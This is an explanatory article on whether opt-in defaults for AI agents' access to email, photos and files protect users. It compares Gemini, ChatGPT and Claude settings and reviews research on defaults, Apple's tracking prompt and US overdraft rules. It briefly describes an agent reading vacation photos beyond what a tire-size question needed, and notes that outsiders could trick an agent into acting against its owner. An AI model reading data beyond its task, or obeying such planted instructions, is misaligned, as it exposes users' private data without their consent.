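# Do opt-in defaults for AI agents' access to personal data protect users?

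## What does opt-in mean for an AI agent, and which assistants use it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching an inbox or booking a trip. Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude began as chatbots, but each can now also work as an agent on the user's own accounts. They can read email, look through files, check a calendar and, in many cases, send messages or change documents. A connected app is a service that the user has linked to an agent so that the agent can read data or take actions in it.

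Companies usually describe AI agents' access to personal data as opt-in. An opt-in setting is off until the user turns it on, while an opt-out setting is on until the user turns it off. Opt-in is generally seen as the more private default, and companies sometimes switch to it under pressure. Microsoft did so after public criticism of Recall, a Windows feature that keeps snapshots of the screen, according to MSPoweruser's *OpenAI reveals that data from free and Plus users is used*. Whether an opt-in default protects users of AI agents depends on what is off by default and what counts as protection.

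### How an agent reaches personal data

To link an account, the user picks a service in the assistant's settings, signs in to it and approves a list of permissions. Usually the assistant never receives the password. Instead, the service issues a token, a credential that works only for the approved permissions and that the user can later revoke. The common standard for this exchange is OAuth, which calls the permissions "scopes". One exception is Apple's iCloud Mail and Calendar, for which the user gives ChatGPT a password created only for that purpose, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Within the approved permissions, the agent can access whatever the user can. Anthropic says that Claude, for example, cannot open a file that the user could not open.

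After that, the user rarely has to mention the app again. Claude can use a linked service when it seems relevant to the request, and Google says Gemini uses available apps automatically. The language model determines from the wording of the request whether a search would help, writes a query, sends it to the service and receives the matching emails, events or files.

When an assistant retrieves an email, the email or a passage from it becomes part of the chat, because a model can work only with material it is given. The answer that draws on it becomes part of the chat too. A copy then exists outside the inbox. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Anthropic stores what Claude retrieves from Gmail, Calendar and Drive on its own servers, together with the chat.

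In *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence*, Google vice president Josh Woodward (2026) describes using a new Gemini feature at a tire shop. While waiting in line, Woodward asked Gemini for the tire size of the family's 2019 Honda minivan. Gemini suggested one set of tires for daily driving and another for all weather, and referred to family road trips to Oklahoma that it had found in Google Photos. When Woodward needed the license plate number at the counter, Gemini read it from a photo and searched Gmail to identify which version of the van it was.

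The plate number could only have come from personal data. The Oklahoma trips are a less clear case, since a question about tire size does not require looking through vacation photos. Overreach is when an agent acts or reads data beyond what the user's task called for. Woodward presents the road trips as a strength of the product, and many users would agree. Others would find the same answer intrusive, which is one reason overreach is hard to measure.

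ChatGPT can use connected information to suggest prompts before the user has asked for anything, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Eligible users can also set up a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Anthropic says that with its Google connectors, Claude looks into the linked account only when a request requires it and retrieves the minimum needed, though a beta feature for meetings works differently.

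### Five decisions behind one label

Anyone who links an inbox to an assistant either decides five things or leaves them to the company: whether the feature is on, which apps it can reach, which individual actions need approval, what else the company may do with the data, and how long the company keeps it. Each has its own default. Woodward's statement that connecting apps is "off by default" covers only the first two.

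In some products, turning on access to personal data is a separate step from linking accounts. Gemini users turn on a master switch, Personal Intelligence, and then link apps to it. ChatGPT and Claude users link services one at a time, and access begins with the first account they link. Opting in can also make access the default in later chats, leaving the user to opt out of each one. According to Google's help page in March 2026, a user could turn Personal Intelligence off for a single chat, but it was on again in the next new chat.

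Assistants differ in how finely they let users choose which apps to connect. In March 2026, Personal Intelligence had four switches, for Google Workspace, Google Photos, Search services and YouTube. The Workspace switch covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive together, so a person who wanted help with appointments also had to give access to their email. Claude has separate connectors for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. Outside Personal Intelligence, Google designs some connected apps to work with Gemini automatically. When a user types "@" and picks an app that is not yet linked, Gemini may ask for permission or link it without asking.

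An agent may also use a permission prompt, which asks the user to allow or deny a single action while the agent works. A standing rule is an instruction set in advance (allow, ask or never) for a whole class of actions, so it replaces many prompts. The standing rules in OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* range from "Always ask" through "Allow read actions" and "Allow low-risk actions" to "Allow all actions". The low-risk rule applies unless another setting overrides it. Under that rule, ChatGPT takes low-risk actions without asking, but it may ask for approval or refuse when the action is sending an email, deleting a file, making a purchase or sharing health information.

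Claude's default depends on the mode. In Gmail, read-only tools start on "Always allow" and tools that write or delete start on "Needs approval", according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. Auto mode changes how writing and deleting are handled, with an automated check that reviews each action, allows those it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky. In an October 22, 2026 update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic announced that new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from the following week. Anthropic warns on its help page that the check can miss risky actions. Users can go back to approving actions by hand.

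Gemini users choose among "Don't allow", "Allow once", "Allow for this chat" and "Always allow". Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, last updated in October 2026, does not identify any of these as the default. Before Gemini makes a phone call on a user's behalf, the user must review and agree to the information it will share.

These settings control when the agent asks, but they don't limit what it can reach. OpenAI says that changing an app permission doesn't change the underlying access, so a person who picks "Always ask" for a linked inbox has still linked the whole inbox. To remove that access, the person must disconnect the account.

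Secondary use is the use of data for something other than the task it was shared for, such as model training, human review or advertising. On training, the three companies start from different places:

- OpenAI starts with training on. OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* describes a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", which is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts.
- Anthropic makes people choose. Under Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025), new users of the consumer plans pick a preference at sign-up. Existing users had until October 8, 2025, after which they had to make a selection to go on using Claude.
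- Google ties training to a setting called Keep activity. While it is on, Google saves chats, uses them to train its models and has human reviewers read some of them.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all promise not to train directly on email and files in linked Google accounts, but none extends that promise to the assistant's replies, which may repeat what an email contained. Google does not train directly on a person's Gmail inbox or photo library, but it does train on prompts and responses after filtering out or obscuring personal data. OpenAI does not train its general models on data taken directly from connected Google apps, except for material the user pastes in, conversations sent as feedback, and data that appears in ChatGPT's responses. Anthropic excludes what its connectors retrieve, but if the user has allowed training, it may train on Claude's replies, including any details from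 the inbox. For connected apps from companies other than Google, OpenAI says it may train on the information while the training setting is on, with extra restrictions for some sources.

Google's *Gemini features in Photos privacy hub* similarly rules out any use of Photos data for ads unless the user links Photos to a service that carries ads, such as Search.

The last of the five is how long the data stays, which few people are likely to think about while linking an account. Google deletes Gemini activity after 18 months unless the user picks 3 months, 36 months or no automatic deletion. It keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. OpenAI keeps a regular ChatGPT chat until the user deletes it, then schedules it for permanent removal within 30 days unless it has security or legal reasons to hold it longer, according to *Chat and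 file retention in ChatGPT*. Anthropic also removes a deleted chat within 30 days, but if the user has allowed training, it can keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, according to *How long do you store my data?*. Unlinking an app does not shorten these periods, and both Google and OpenAI tell users that it does not delete existing chats.

### The defaults side by side

The table compares the defaults for personal accounts in December 2026, based mainly on the makers' help pages. It does not include assistants from Microsoft, Apple or Meta.

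| Decision | Gemini (Google) | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Claude (Anthropic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the feature on | Off: the user opts in to Personal Intelligence | No master switch: access starts when the user links an account | No master switch: access starts when the user links an account |
| Choosing which apps to link | The user links all, some or none; outside Personal Intelligence, some apps work automatically | The user links each service; a few apps need no sign-in | The user links each service |
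| Approving single actions | Four choices, from "Don't allow" to "Always allow"; phone calls always need agreement | "Allow low-risk actions" | Reading needs no approval. For sending and changing things: an automated check in Auto mode (the default announced for Pro and Max), the user's approval otherwise |
| Allowing secondary use (training) | Follows Keep activity, which must be on for Gmail, Calendar and Drive to work with Gemini | On for Free, Plus and Pro, with limits on linked Google data | The user must choose; Anthropic excludes data from its Google connectors |
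| Setting how long data is kept | 18 months; up to three years for chats that reviewers have read | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days; up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training |

All three companies leave linking off by default, or nearly so, but the defaults are looser once a user links an inbox. If the user changes nothing else, ChatGPT takes low-risk actions without asking, and OpenAI may train on the conversation. Claude reads the inbox without asking, and on most paid personal plans it leaves the judgment about risky actions to software. None of the three companies deletes the resulting chats within a few weeks unless the user takes action.

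Data settings chosen in one product can also apply in another. People can use ChatGPT through Apple's software, and if they connect a ChatGPT account there, OpenAI applies the account's existing data preferences, according to OpenAI's *How your data is handled when you use ChatGPT through Apple's integrations*. If they never opened the training setting in ChatGPT, its default applies there too.

### Personal Intelligence at launch

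Google launched Personal Intelligence on January 14, 2026 as a beta for US subscribers to its paid AI Pro and AI Ultra plans. It was limited to personal accounts, and Google said it would later expand to more countries and the free tier. The feature lets Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search together, whereas earlier links mostly let it look things up in one app at a time. Linking was off by default, and users could choose which apps to include and change their choices at any time.

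Google required new consent for Personal Intelligence, even from people who had already linked apps to Gemini. Their existing links kept working, but only for limited functions such as basic retrieval. Once they began to turn on Personal Intelligence, Google switched those links off and had them choose again. Eligible users saw a card that led to three options: "Connect all", "Choose apps" and "Don't connect". On its face this is a real opt-in with a visible way to refuse, although linking everything took one tap and choosing individual apps took several.

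In addition to the card, Google's March 2026 requirements said a user had to have the Keep activity setting on. Personalization from searches required the Web & App Activity setting, and personalization from YouTube required viewing history. To include Google Photos, the user had to turn on grouping by face, tell Google which face was theirs, and let Google estimate missing photo locations.

Gemini users who want the assistant to search Gmail have to leave the Keep activity setting on. Of the requirements, this one has the widest consequences, because the same setting lets Google train on chats and show some of them to reviewers. ChatGPT and Claude users can link Gmail and still refuse training. Linking Gmail to Gemini is opt-in, but training and review are close to compulsory for anyone who wants the link.

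### Gmail's regional defaults

Personal Intelligence also required Google's "smart features" for its other products to be on before Gemini could reach Gmail, Calendar or Drive. Smart features analyze the contents of a person's Google apps. For example, they suggest text while the person writes an email, show summary cards for orders on their way, and add flights to the calendar automatically. In 2025 Google built Gemini into these features, which were reportedly on by default in the United States and off by default in the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and Switzerland.

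Google's help page confirms the second half of that report. The settings are off by default for people who live in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, and for businesses and schools based there. Google does not explicitly say that the settings are on by default in the United States, but listing the places where they are off would make little sense otherwise. Outside observers read it the same way. For example, Brinkmann (2025), in *Gemini in Gmail may have been enabled by default*, reported that the default depends on where the user lives.

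Brinkmann also found the features on in one account despite Google's stated regional default. One account is weak evidence, and an earlier choice might explain it. The security company Malwarebytes relayed reports from users who had found the settings already on in *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power "smart features"*, an article it later corrected. Google's regional policy is therefore well documented, but there is less evidence that every user's settings match it.

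Personal Intelligence is opt-in, but it relies on a separate setting called smart features. That setting is on by default in the United States, so an American who turns on Personal Intelligence has probably never had to agree to smart features. In the UK and Japan, both settings are off by default, and a user must turn on both before Gemini can read their inbox. An agent can therefore be off by default while the data processing it relies on is opt-out.

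### Three meanings of "protect"

Protecting users can mean any of three results, and an opt-in design can achieve one without the others.

The clearest effect of an opt-in default is that an agent can reach the email or photos of fewer people than if the setting had started on. Why the setting is off makes no difference, so someone who has never heard of Personal Intelligence is as far out of its reach as someone who read the terms and refused. Gmail's regional rule directly affects how many people are exposed, and so do companies' efforts to persuade people to switch a setting on. These efforts can include deceptive design (also called a dark pattern), an interface that steers people towards a choice they would not otherwise make.

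A second result is whether the people who are exposed chose that exposure knowingly. Informed consent is agreement by someone who understands what they are agreeing to and is free to refuse. A person may understand that Google trains on chats but be unable to refuse while keeping Gmail linked, or be free to refuse but not know that training is involved. Because one label covers five decisions, people can also understand one decision and not the others. They may know that the assistant will search their mail but not that a reviewed chat may be kept after they delete it. Asking more often does not necessarily help, because people pay less attention to repeated requests for agreement, which is called consent fatigue.

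Protection can also mean limiting harm to people who opt in. An opt-in default alone doesn't do this, because these people have already turned the setting on. Their safety depends on how far the agent can overreach before something stops it, who else uses the data, how long copies remain, and whether an outsider can trick the agent into working against its owner. Anthropic's move to Auto mode affects this kind of protection because it changes what Claude may do in a linked inbox without asking, even if it doesn't change how many people link one or what they understand when they do. In this sense, an agent that was on for everyone but could read very little and kept nothing could protect people better than one that only well-informed volunteers had switched on but that could forward their mail to a stranger.

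## How much does a default change what people do?

Defaults change behavior a great deal on average, but the effect varies widely. In experiments with a yes-or-no choice, about 27 percentage points more people ended up with an option when it was preselected than when they had to select it themselves. After Apple required iPhone apps to ask before tracking people, the share of US ad traffic on Apple devices that advertisers could track fell from 73% to 18%. But some experiments found no effect. How many people leave an AI agent's access off because that is the default depends on why people keep defaults, and on whether those reasons apply to a choice like linking an inbox.

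### Why people keep defaults

Researchers usually give three explanations, which Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, call ease, endorsement and endowment.

The simplest reason people keep a default is that keeping it takes no effort, while changing it takes time and attention, and they can always put it off. A ChatGPT user who objects to the default on training has to learn that the setting exists, find it and switch it off. Someone who means to do this but forgets keeps the default, as does someone who doesn't mind it. Whoever sets the default can also make it harder to change. Chile once let people opt out of organ donation by ticking a box when they renewed an identity card, and later required a notarized statement.

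Endorsement means that people read the default as advice. If an assistant comes with access to photos turned on, a new user might suppose that the maker judged it safe and useful for most people. If access is off, they might think it is optional or a little risky. This effect depends on how much people trust whoever chose the default. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less influence on people who distrusted the source.

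Endowment is the tendency to treat what one already has as the starting point and to count departures from it as gains or losses. Because losses usually weigh more than gains of the same size, people tend to keep the default. For example, Gmail's smart features are on by default in the United States and off by default in the United Kingdom. Users in both countries face the same choice between some privacy and conveniences such as order cards and flights that appear in the calendar, but an American who turns the features off sees the conveniences as the loss, while a Briton who turns them on sees the privacy as the loss.

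It is hard to say which mechanism matters most. Jachimowicz and colleagues had two trained raters score how strongly each study they collected was likely to trigger each mechanism. Defaults had larger effects where endorsement and endowment scored high, and ease made no measurable difference. This is weak evidence that ease doesn't matter, because few of the studies varied how hard it was to switch and the raters judged from descriptions of the designs.

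*The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that defaults matter most in quick decisions and have little or no effect in slower ones. Tapping through a setup card is a very quick decision, so the default probably matters there.

### What the experiments found

Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) ran the experiment closest to this subject, which is also one of the oldest. In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, they asked 277 members of an online panel whether researchers could contact them about more health surveys. Each person saw one of four versions of the question. When people had to tick a box to be notified, 48.2% agreed. When they had to tick a box *not* to be notified, 96.3% ended up agreeing.

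Those two versions differ in wording as well as in the default, so Johnson and colleagues ran a second experiment with 235 people to separate the two effects. With the wording "Notify me about more health surveys", 59.9% agreed when "No" was already selected, 89.2% when "Yes" was, and 88.5% when neither was and people had to choose. In this case, many people who would have agreed if asked did not agree when the default was "No". They warn against reading too much into that, since members of a survey panel are unusually fond of surveys.

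The result has not held up well. In *Defaults versus framing* (2023), Chandrashekar, Adelina and colleagues repeated the second experiment with 1,920 people in the United States and found no overall default effect, with 61.1% agreeing under opt-in and 60.5% under opt-out. Wording had a large effect, with 91.7% agreeing under the positive version and 28.9% under the negative one. Some of that gap may be confusion, because people who wanted to be notified had to answer "No" to "Do NOT notify me". With the positive wording, agreement was so high (88.6% under opt-in and 93.1% under opt-out) that the default had little room to change it.

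Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest either that the original study, with about 39 people per version, was too small to trust, or that attitudes to online surveys have changed. They also repeated an experiment on organ donation and did find a default effect, though a smaller one. In the original experiment, 42% agreed to donate when they had to opt in and 82% when they had to opt out. In the replication, the figures were 62.5% and 73.5%, so the gap shrank from 40 points to 11.

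Jachimowicz and colleagues combined 58 sets of results covering 73,675 people. On average, the opt-out version raised the outcome it favoured by 0.68 standard deviations, conventionally a medium-sized effect. In the 38 sets where people made a yes-or-no choice, the average effect was the 27 points mentioned above. Results varied widely. Forty-six sets showed a significant effect in the expected direction, ten showed no significant effect, and two showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Almost none of this variation was due to chance, so the average is a poor guide to any single setting. Effects were larger in decisions about buying a product or service and smaller in environmental ones.

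### Do published studies exaggerate?

Journals are more likely to publish striking results than dull ones, so an average of published studies can overstate an effect. This problem led to a serious dispute over nudges, which change how a choice is presented but leave every option open. Defaults are one type of nudge. In 2022 Mertens and colleagues combined more than 200 nudge studies and reported an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations.

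Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022) reanalyzed the same data in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*. They estimated how likely studies with weak results were to go unpublished and corrected for it. The average effect fell from 0.43 to 0.04, and they concluded that no evidence remained that nudges work.

The reanalysis was less negative about defaults, though, than its title suggests. Mertens and colleagues had sorted nudges into three groups. Maier and colleagues found evidence that the average effect was zero for nudges that give people information and for nudges that help people follow through on a decision. Defaults belong to the third group, nudges that change how options are arranged. The estimated effect for that group fell from 0.58 to 0.12, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.43, and Maier and colleagues call the evidence undecided. The group also includes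 other techniques, so the estimate isn't specific to defaults.

Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) criticized the same meta-analysis on similar grounds in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, but named defaults as an exception. This is not independent support, because they cite the meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues for that exception. Jachimowicz and colleagues did test for missing studies, and the test suggested that the missing results had *larger* effects. They advise caution about this finding, since such tests are unreliable when results differ as much as these do.

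Government trials are a useful check because researchers can obtain all of them, not only the published ones. DellaVigna and Linos compared 126 trials run by two nudge units with trials in academic journals. According to *Exploring open science practices in behavioural public policy research*, nudges raised take-up by 8.7 points in the journals and by 1.4 points in the units' own trials. The trials tested many kinds of nudge, so the same drop can't be assumed for defaults. Together with the organ-donation replication, it is still a good reason to think that 27 points is too high for the kind of question researchers put to volunteers. It is less clear that 27 points is too high for settings on people's own phones, where they are busy and nobody is watching whether they answer.

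### What happened when Apple switched the default

The best evidence on personal data comes from iPhones. Until April 2021, an app could read a phone's advertising identifier, a number that lets companies recognize the same device across apps, unless the owner had switched this off in the settings. Apple's App Tracking Transparency reversed that default. An app must now ask to track the user through a standard prompt, with one button to allow it and one to refuse, and an app that never asks doesn't get the identifier.

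*Economic Impact of Opt-in versus Opt-out Requirements for Personal Data Usage* (Kraft, Skiera and Koschella, 2023) measured the change with data from a company that bids for ad space on its clients' behalf, covering about 30 billion ad slots a day in 19 countries. In the United States, the trackable share fell by 55 percentage points. The share on Android phones, where nothing comparable changed, stayed at about 94%. Across the 19 countries, the average drop was 46 points, and the smallest, in Indonesia, was 24.

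The authors also broke the US figure down step by step for single days. On April 1, 2021, 93% of Apple users were adults (apps may not track children), and 79% of those had left tracking on, which gives 74%. On March 31, 2022 there were more steps:

- 93% were adults
- 54% of those had not blocked all tracking requests in the phone's settings
- apps had asked 93% of the rest
- 36% of the people asked had agreed

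Multiplied together, these come to 17%. The second step is surprising because the share of adults who blocked tracking for the whole phone rose from 21% to 46%, although they could now refuse app by app. Some were probably tired of the prompts. So the new rule changed what happened to people who did nothing, and it also led many people to refuse actively.

These are shares of ads, not people, so someone who spends hours in free games affects them more than someone who rarely opens an app. The study is a working paper, and one of its three authors runs an advertising technology company.

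### Why published opt-in rates disagree

More recent figures come from companies that sell measurement tools to advertisers, and they differ mainly because the companies count different people.

| Source | Rate | Who is counted |
|---|---|---|
| Kraft and colleagues, US, March 2022 | 17% | All ad traffic on Apple devices, including children and people no app has asked |
| Adjust, second quarter of 2025 | 35% | People who saw the prompt |
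| AppsFlyer, April 2025 | 50% | "Users" worldwide, with no further detail |
| Rosenfelder (AppsFlyer), undated | 40% | People who saw the prompt |
| Rosenfelder (AppsFlyer), undated | 30% | The same, plus people who never see it because of their age or settings |

Adjust's *ATT opt-in rates* (2025) reports an average opt-in rate of 35%, up from 34% two years earlier. The rate was 50% for sports games and 14% for education apps, and 50% in Brazil and 27% in Australia. The average rose faster at first. IAPP's *Apple's ATT opt-in rates at 25% overall* cites Adjust figures of 16% in May 2021 and 25% in its 2022 report. Adjust's competitor AppsFlyer (2025) reports that half of users worldwide consent.

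AppsFlyer's explanation of its method gives a lower number. Rosenfelder argues in *Redefining ATT opt-in measurement* that the true opt-in rate is 40%, because only people who see the prompt can answer it. Counting children and people who have blocked all requests lowers the rate to 30%. Rosenfelder excludes both groups, reasoning that advertisers could never target them. That makes sense for a marketer measuring how well a prompt works, but a count of how many people are exposed should include those who blocked every request, since they refused most clearly.

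Even the highest of these rates is well below the 73% rate when tracking was on by default. But Apple didn't only change the default. It also had apps ask people for permission, in wording that Apple controlled. Baviskar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) showed 11,000 adults in the US and UK either this prompt or the one Apple uses to ask for consent to personalized ads in its own apps. Agreement was 12.4 points lower with the prompt for other companies' apps. Both prompts are opt-in, so the difference came from how Apple asked.

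A similar change happened with notifications, which Android used to allow by default while iPhones required consent. Airship (2026), which sells notification software, reports that the gap in opt-in rates between the two has closed now that Android 13 and later versions are in general use.

### When asking raises the number

Asking people can also increase the data a company gets. Godinho de Matos and Adjerid (2022), in *Consumer Consent and Firm Targeting After GDPR*, ran an experiment with a large telecommunications company in Europe. Consent went up when the company began asking customers in the clear and active way required by the stricter consent rules of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law.

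*Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a review of research on the law, describes an experiment covering 33,629 households. Agreement to the use of data on how a household used its services was 27.6%, compared with 4.3% otherwise. For profiling, it was 64% compared with 53%. For location tracking and sharing data with third parties, it barely changed, at 4.7% compared with 3.5%. Customers seem to have distinguished between the requests and kept refusing the more sensitive ones. The company's sales rose, its marketing became more effective and customers took on longer commitments, apparently because it could now target the households that were open to offers.

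Apple's prompt lowered the number of people sharing data and the telecom company's request raised it, but in both cases a direct question moved the numbers away from the old default and towards what people say when asked. Before Apple's change, apps did not have to ask, and about 73% of US ad traffic on Apple devices was trackable. Without the telecom company's new request, only 4.3% of households allowed the use of data on their services. Their answers depend on what the request is for, who is asking and how.

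AI agents fall somewhere between a direct question and a silent setting. No maker appears to publish the share of its users who have linked an inbox, so we can't compare their activation rates with Apple's. Google's setup card for Personal Intelligence asks people directly, which is closer to Apple's prompt. ChatGPT and Claude users who have to find the list of apps in settings are closer to a silent "off", where far fewer people are likely to act. In an extreme case, *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), a field study of cookie notices, estimated that fewer than 0.1% of users would actively agree to third-party cookies if websites followed data protection by default. The rate for an assistant that can search email should be higher, because it offers the user something in return and third-party cookies mostly do not, but any estimate of how much higher would be a guess.

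### An example with 1,000 users

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that 1,000 people use an assistant that can read email. If they all understood what linking an inbox involves, 300 would agree and 700 would refuse, but few of them have looked into it. Whatever the default is, one in ten people in each group changes it, on impulse or by accident.

| | Off by default | On by default |
|---|---|---|
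| Would agree if informed (300): access on | 30 | 270 |
| Would refuse if informed (700): access on | 70 | 630 |
| Total exposed | 100 | 900 |
| Share of exposed people who would have refused | 70% | 70% |
| Would agree if informed, but access off | 270 | 30 |

Turning access off by default cuts the number of people exposed from 900 to 100. It protects 560 people who would have refused access had they understood it. This is a large benefit, and it doesn't require users to read anything.

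But nobody made a more informed choice. Of the 100 people who turned access on, 70 would have refused if they had known more, the same proportion as among the 900 who did nothing. A maker could still truthfully report that all 100 opted in.

Real people don't choose this randomly. Those who want help with their email are more likely to turn the feature on, so willing users should make up more than the 30% of opt-ins in the example. Suppose that 120 of the 300 willing users turned it on, and only 35 of the other 700. Then 155 people would be exposed, and about 23% of them would have refused if informed. This improvement comes from differences in who opts in. The default doesn't inform anyone, so the 35 still don't know what they agreed to.

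### The case against starting with access off

The bottom row of the table shows the main objection to an opt-in default. Of the 300 people who would have wanted the feature if they understood it, 270 never get it. They miss out for the same reasons that others are protected. They don't get round to turning the feature on, or they assume that a setting left off isn't meant for them. Pensions are the standard example. When one employer made enrollment in its retirement plan automatic, participation among new employees rose from 49% to 86% (Madrian and Shea, cited in Johnson and colleagues), and few people think those workers would have been better off left to sign up by themselves.

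The strength of the objection depends on how many people would agree if they understood the choice. If 300 of 1,000 people are willing to give access and 700 aren't, an "off" default leaves 340 with a setting they wouldn't have chosen, and an "on" default leaves 660. If 700 were willing and 300 weren't, the totals would be reversed. Makers of assistants may well believe that most of their users are willing. Outsiders can't check this without published activation rates and knowledge of what users would say once they understood the choice.

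Makers also lose when fewer people opt in. An assistant that learns from use improves more slowly when few people connect it to their email, because its maker sees fewer examples of where it fails. Losing access to data can also reduce revenue. Advertisers paid about 51% more for ads shown to trackable people in the United States, and Kraft and colleagues estimate that Apple's change cost app publishers 21% of their ad revenue from Apple users.

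The change harmed apps less than that figure might suggest. In *Did Apple's App Tracking Transparency Framework Harm the App Ecosystem?*, Cheyre, Leyden and colleagues (2026) compared apps in Apple's store with similar apps in Google's over the eighteen months around the change. Fewer new apps appeared at first, but the number recovered within weeks. Developers shifted slightly from advertising towards payments, and most effects were too small to matter economically. The study could not observe developers' profits, and the apps that struggled most may have been ones that few people valued.

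For AI agents, how much training data a company loses depends less on the default for linking accounts than on the separate default for training. By default, OpenAI can learn from a person's chats whether or not they link an inbox, though without the link it sees fewer examples of the assistant working with email. Google ties linking to its Keep activity setting, so it also loses training data from each person who leaves the link off but would otherwise have turned Keep activity on to get it.

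Sharing data by mistake is also harder to undo than missing a useful feature. Someone who would have liked the feature can turn it on a month later, having lost a month's convenience, while someone who never wanted it can unlink their inbox after a month but can't recall what the assistant has already copied. A maker could avoid much of the missed use without risking unwanted sharing by selecting nothing in advance and requiring an answer, as Johnson and colleagues recommended in 2002.

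## Can a company steer people past a setting that is off?

Yes, if the company has a reason to and can reach people while they are deciding. In 2010, US regulators barred banks from charging certain overdraft fees unless the customer had agreed to them. By 2012, some large banks were getting that agreement on more than half of their new accounts. The law professor Lauren Willis (2013) used this case in *When Nudges Fail* to argue that an opt-in default protects people only if no company has both the motive and the means to move them out of it. Companies that make AI assistants have the means to move users out of an opt-in default and at least some motive to do so.

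### Why some defaults slip

Willis calls a default "sticky" if more people stay with it than would have chosen it, and "slippery" if it fails to hold them. Automatic enrollment in a workplace pension is sticky partly because everyone involved wants it to be. The employer and the company that runs the plan both gain when workers stay in, so nobody phones them at home to talk them out of it. Willis lists four conditions under which a default is likely to slip:

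- A company opposes the default strongly enough to spend money on moving people out of it.
- That company can reach people when they are in a position to switch.
- People find the choice confusing.
- People have weak or conflicting preferences about it.

People also keep defaults when they don't understand a choice or don't care much about it, because they tend to follow the nearest cue. If nobody is selling anything, that cue is the default, but a sales pitch can easily replace it.

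A company's financial motive affects how hard it pushes for consent. A 2009 US law required credit card companies to get consent before charging customers for going over their credit limit. It also restricted the size of the fees, and most card companies decided that the money they could still earn did not justify a campaign for consent. Banks faced a similar consent rule for overdrafts but no such limit on fees, and many campaigned hard for consent.

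### The overdraft rule

An overdraft happens when a customer spends more than the account holds and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fee. At US banks in 2006, the median debit card overdraft was about $20 and the median fee was $27. For a customer who repaid in a week, the fee was equivalent to an annual interest rate of more than 7,000%. About 14% of customers overdrew five or more times a year, and they paid over 90% of the fees.

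Under the 2010 rule, a bank could charge for overdrafts at cash machines and on one-off card purchases only if the customer had agreed. The regulators cited research on pension enrollment and expected most people to stay with the default. They also expected banks to look for ways around it, so they required a separate notice describing the fees, a confirmation to everyone who agreed, and equal account terms for those who didn't.

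Most people kept the default at first, but the customers the regulators most wanted to protect were the least likely to keep it. At a group of large banks studied by the US consumer finance regulator, customers had agreed to overdraft coverage on 15% of all accounts by the end of 2010. Among customers who had overdrawn more than ten times in the first half of that year, 45% had agreed, and 66% had at the banks with the highest rates. Small community banks that offered coverage reported that customers had agreed to it on 60% of all accounts. By one industry estimate, total overdraft revenue fell by less than 15%, though that total includes fees on checks, which the rule didn't cover.

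Banks focused on frequent overdrafters because those customers brought in the most money. Banks phoned these customers at home, approached them in branches and posted staff beside cash machines. Some banks showed online customers a screen they could not pass without answering yes or no. New customers had to tick one box or the other, so staying with the default took as much effort as leaving it. Banks also described overdraft coverage as something customers already had and were about to lose. This was true before the rule took effect, but some banks kept saying it for years afterward.

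When consumer groups asked people why they had agreed, almost half said it was at least partly to stop the marketing. Nearly two-thirds wanted to avoid bounced checks, which the rule did not affect, and 60% wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, although no such fee existed. In a separate 2012 survey, more than half of people who had paid an overdraft fee on a card purchase or cash withdrawal did not believe they had ever agreed to the coverage. These figures are rough, because people forget what they have signed and the consumer groups were campaigning against the fees. Willis also concedes that a person can agree for a bad reason and still be better off. Even so, many who agreed had misunderstood the offer.

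### Apple's change as a test of the argument

In *Why Not Privacy by Default?* (2014), Willis applied the same reasoning to online tracking. Willis argued that a company can talk people out of a privacy default without explaining it, whereas supporters of such defaults had assumed the company would have to explain it and so leave people better informed. The article predicted that people would leave many "don't track me" defaults too readily and most "track me" defaults too rarely, and that they would not be well informed under either.

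Apple's 2021 change to iPhone tracking met all four conditions. Advertisers and many app makers opposed it, apps could reach their users every day, few people understood tracking well, and many wanted both privacy and free apps. Yet a year later, the trackable share of US ad traffic on Apple devices was still far below its level before the change.

The most likely reason is that Apple controlled how apps asked. App makers could ask for permission, but they could not redesign the prompt, remove the refuse button or tick a box in advance. Banks had to give customers a standard notice, but they wrote the advertising around it and chose when and how often to ask. So Willis's second condition needs to be narrower, because a company that can reach people is much better able to steer them past a default if it also controls how they are asked.

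### Do AI assistants fit the conditions?

Google keeps Personal Intelligence off by default, designs the invitation to turn it on, and runs the assistant where the invitation appears. No other company stands between Google and its users the way Apple stands between app makers and theirs. In Google's announcement, Woodward said that some users would see an invitation on Gemini's home screen and that others could find the feature in settings. An AI company can reach people whenever they open its product, as a bank can by putting a question on its online banking screen.

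The assistant could also ask for access to the user's email in the middle of a conversation, when that access would make a question easier to answer. The nearest evidence comes from banks, where one customer who had called about something else reported that the employee added overdraft coverage without waiting for an answer. This is a single, extreme complaint, but the setting is similar because a person waiting for help with a task has little patience for a question about permissions.

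AI assistants also meet the conditions on confusion and weak preferences. One "yes" can confuse users by covering separate decisions about access, training and storage. Willis noted that web users say they value privacy highly but do almost nothing to protect it, partly because they also want what they get in exchange for their data. Someone may likewise want help with a full inbox but dislike a company reading it.

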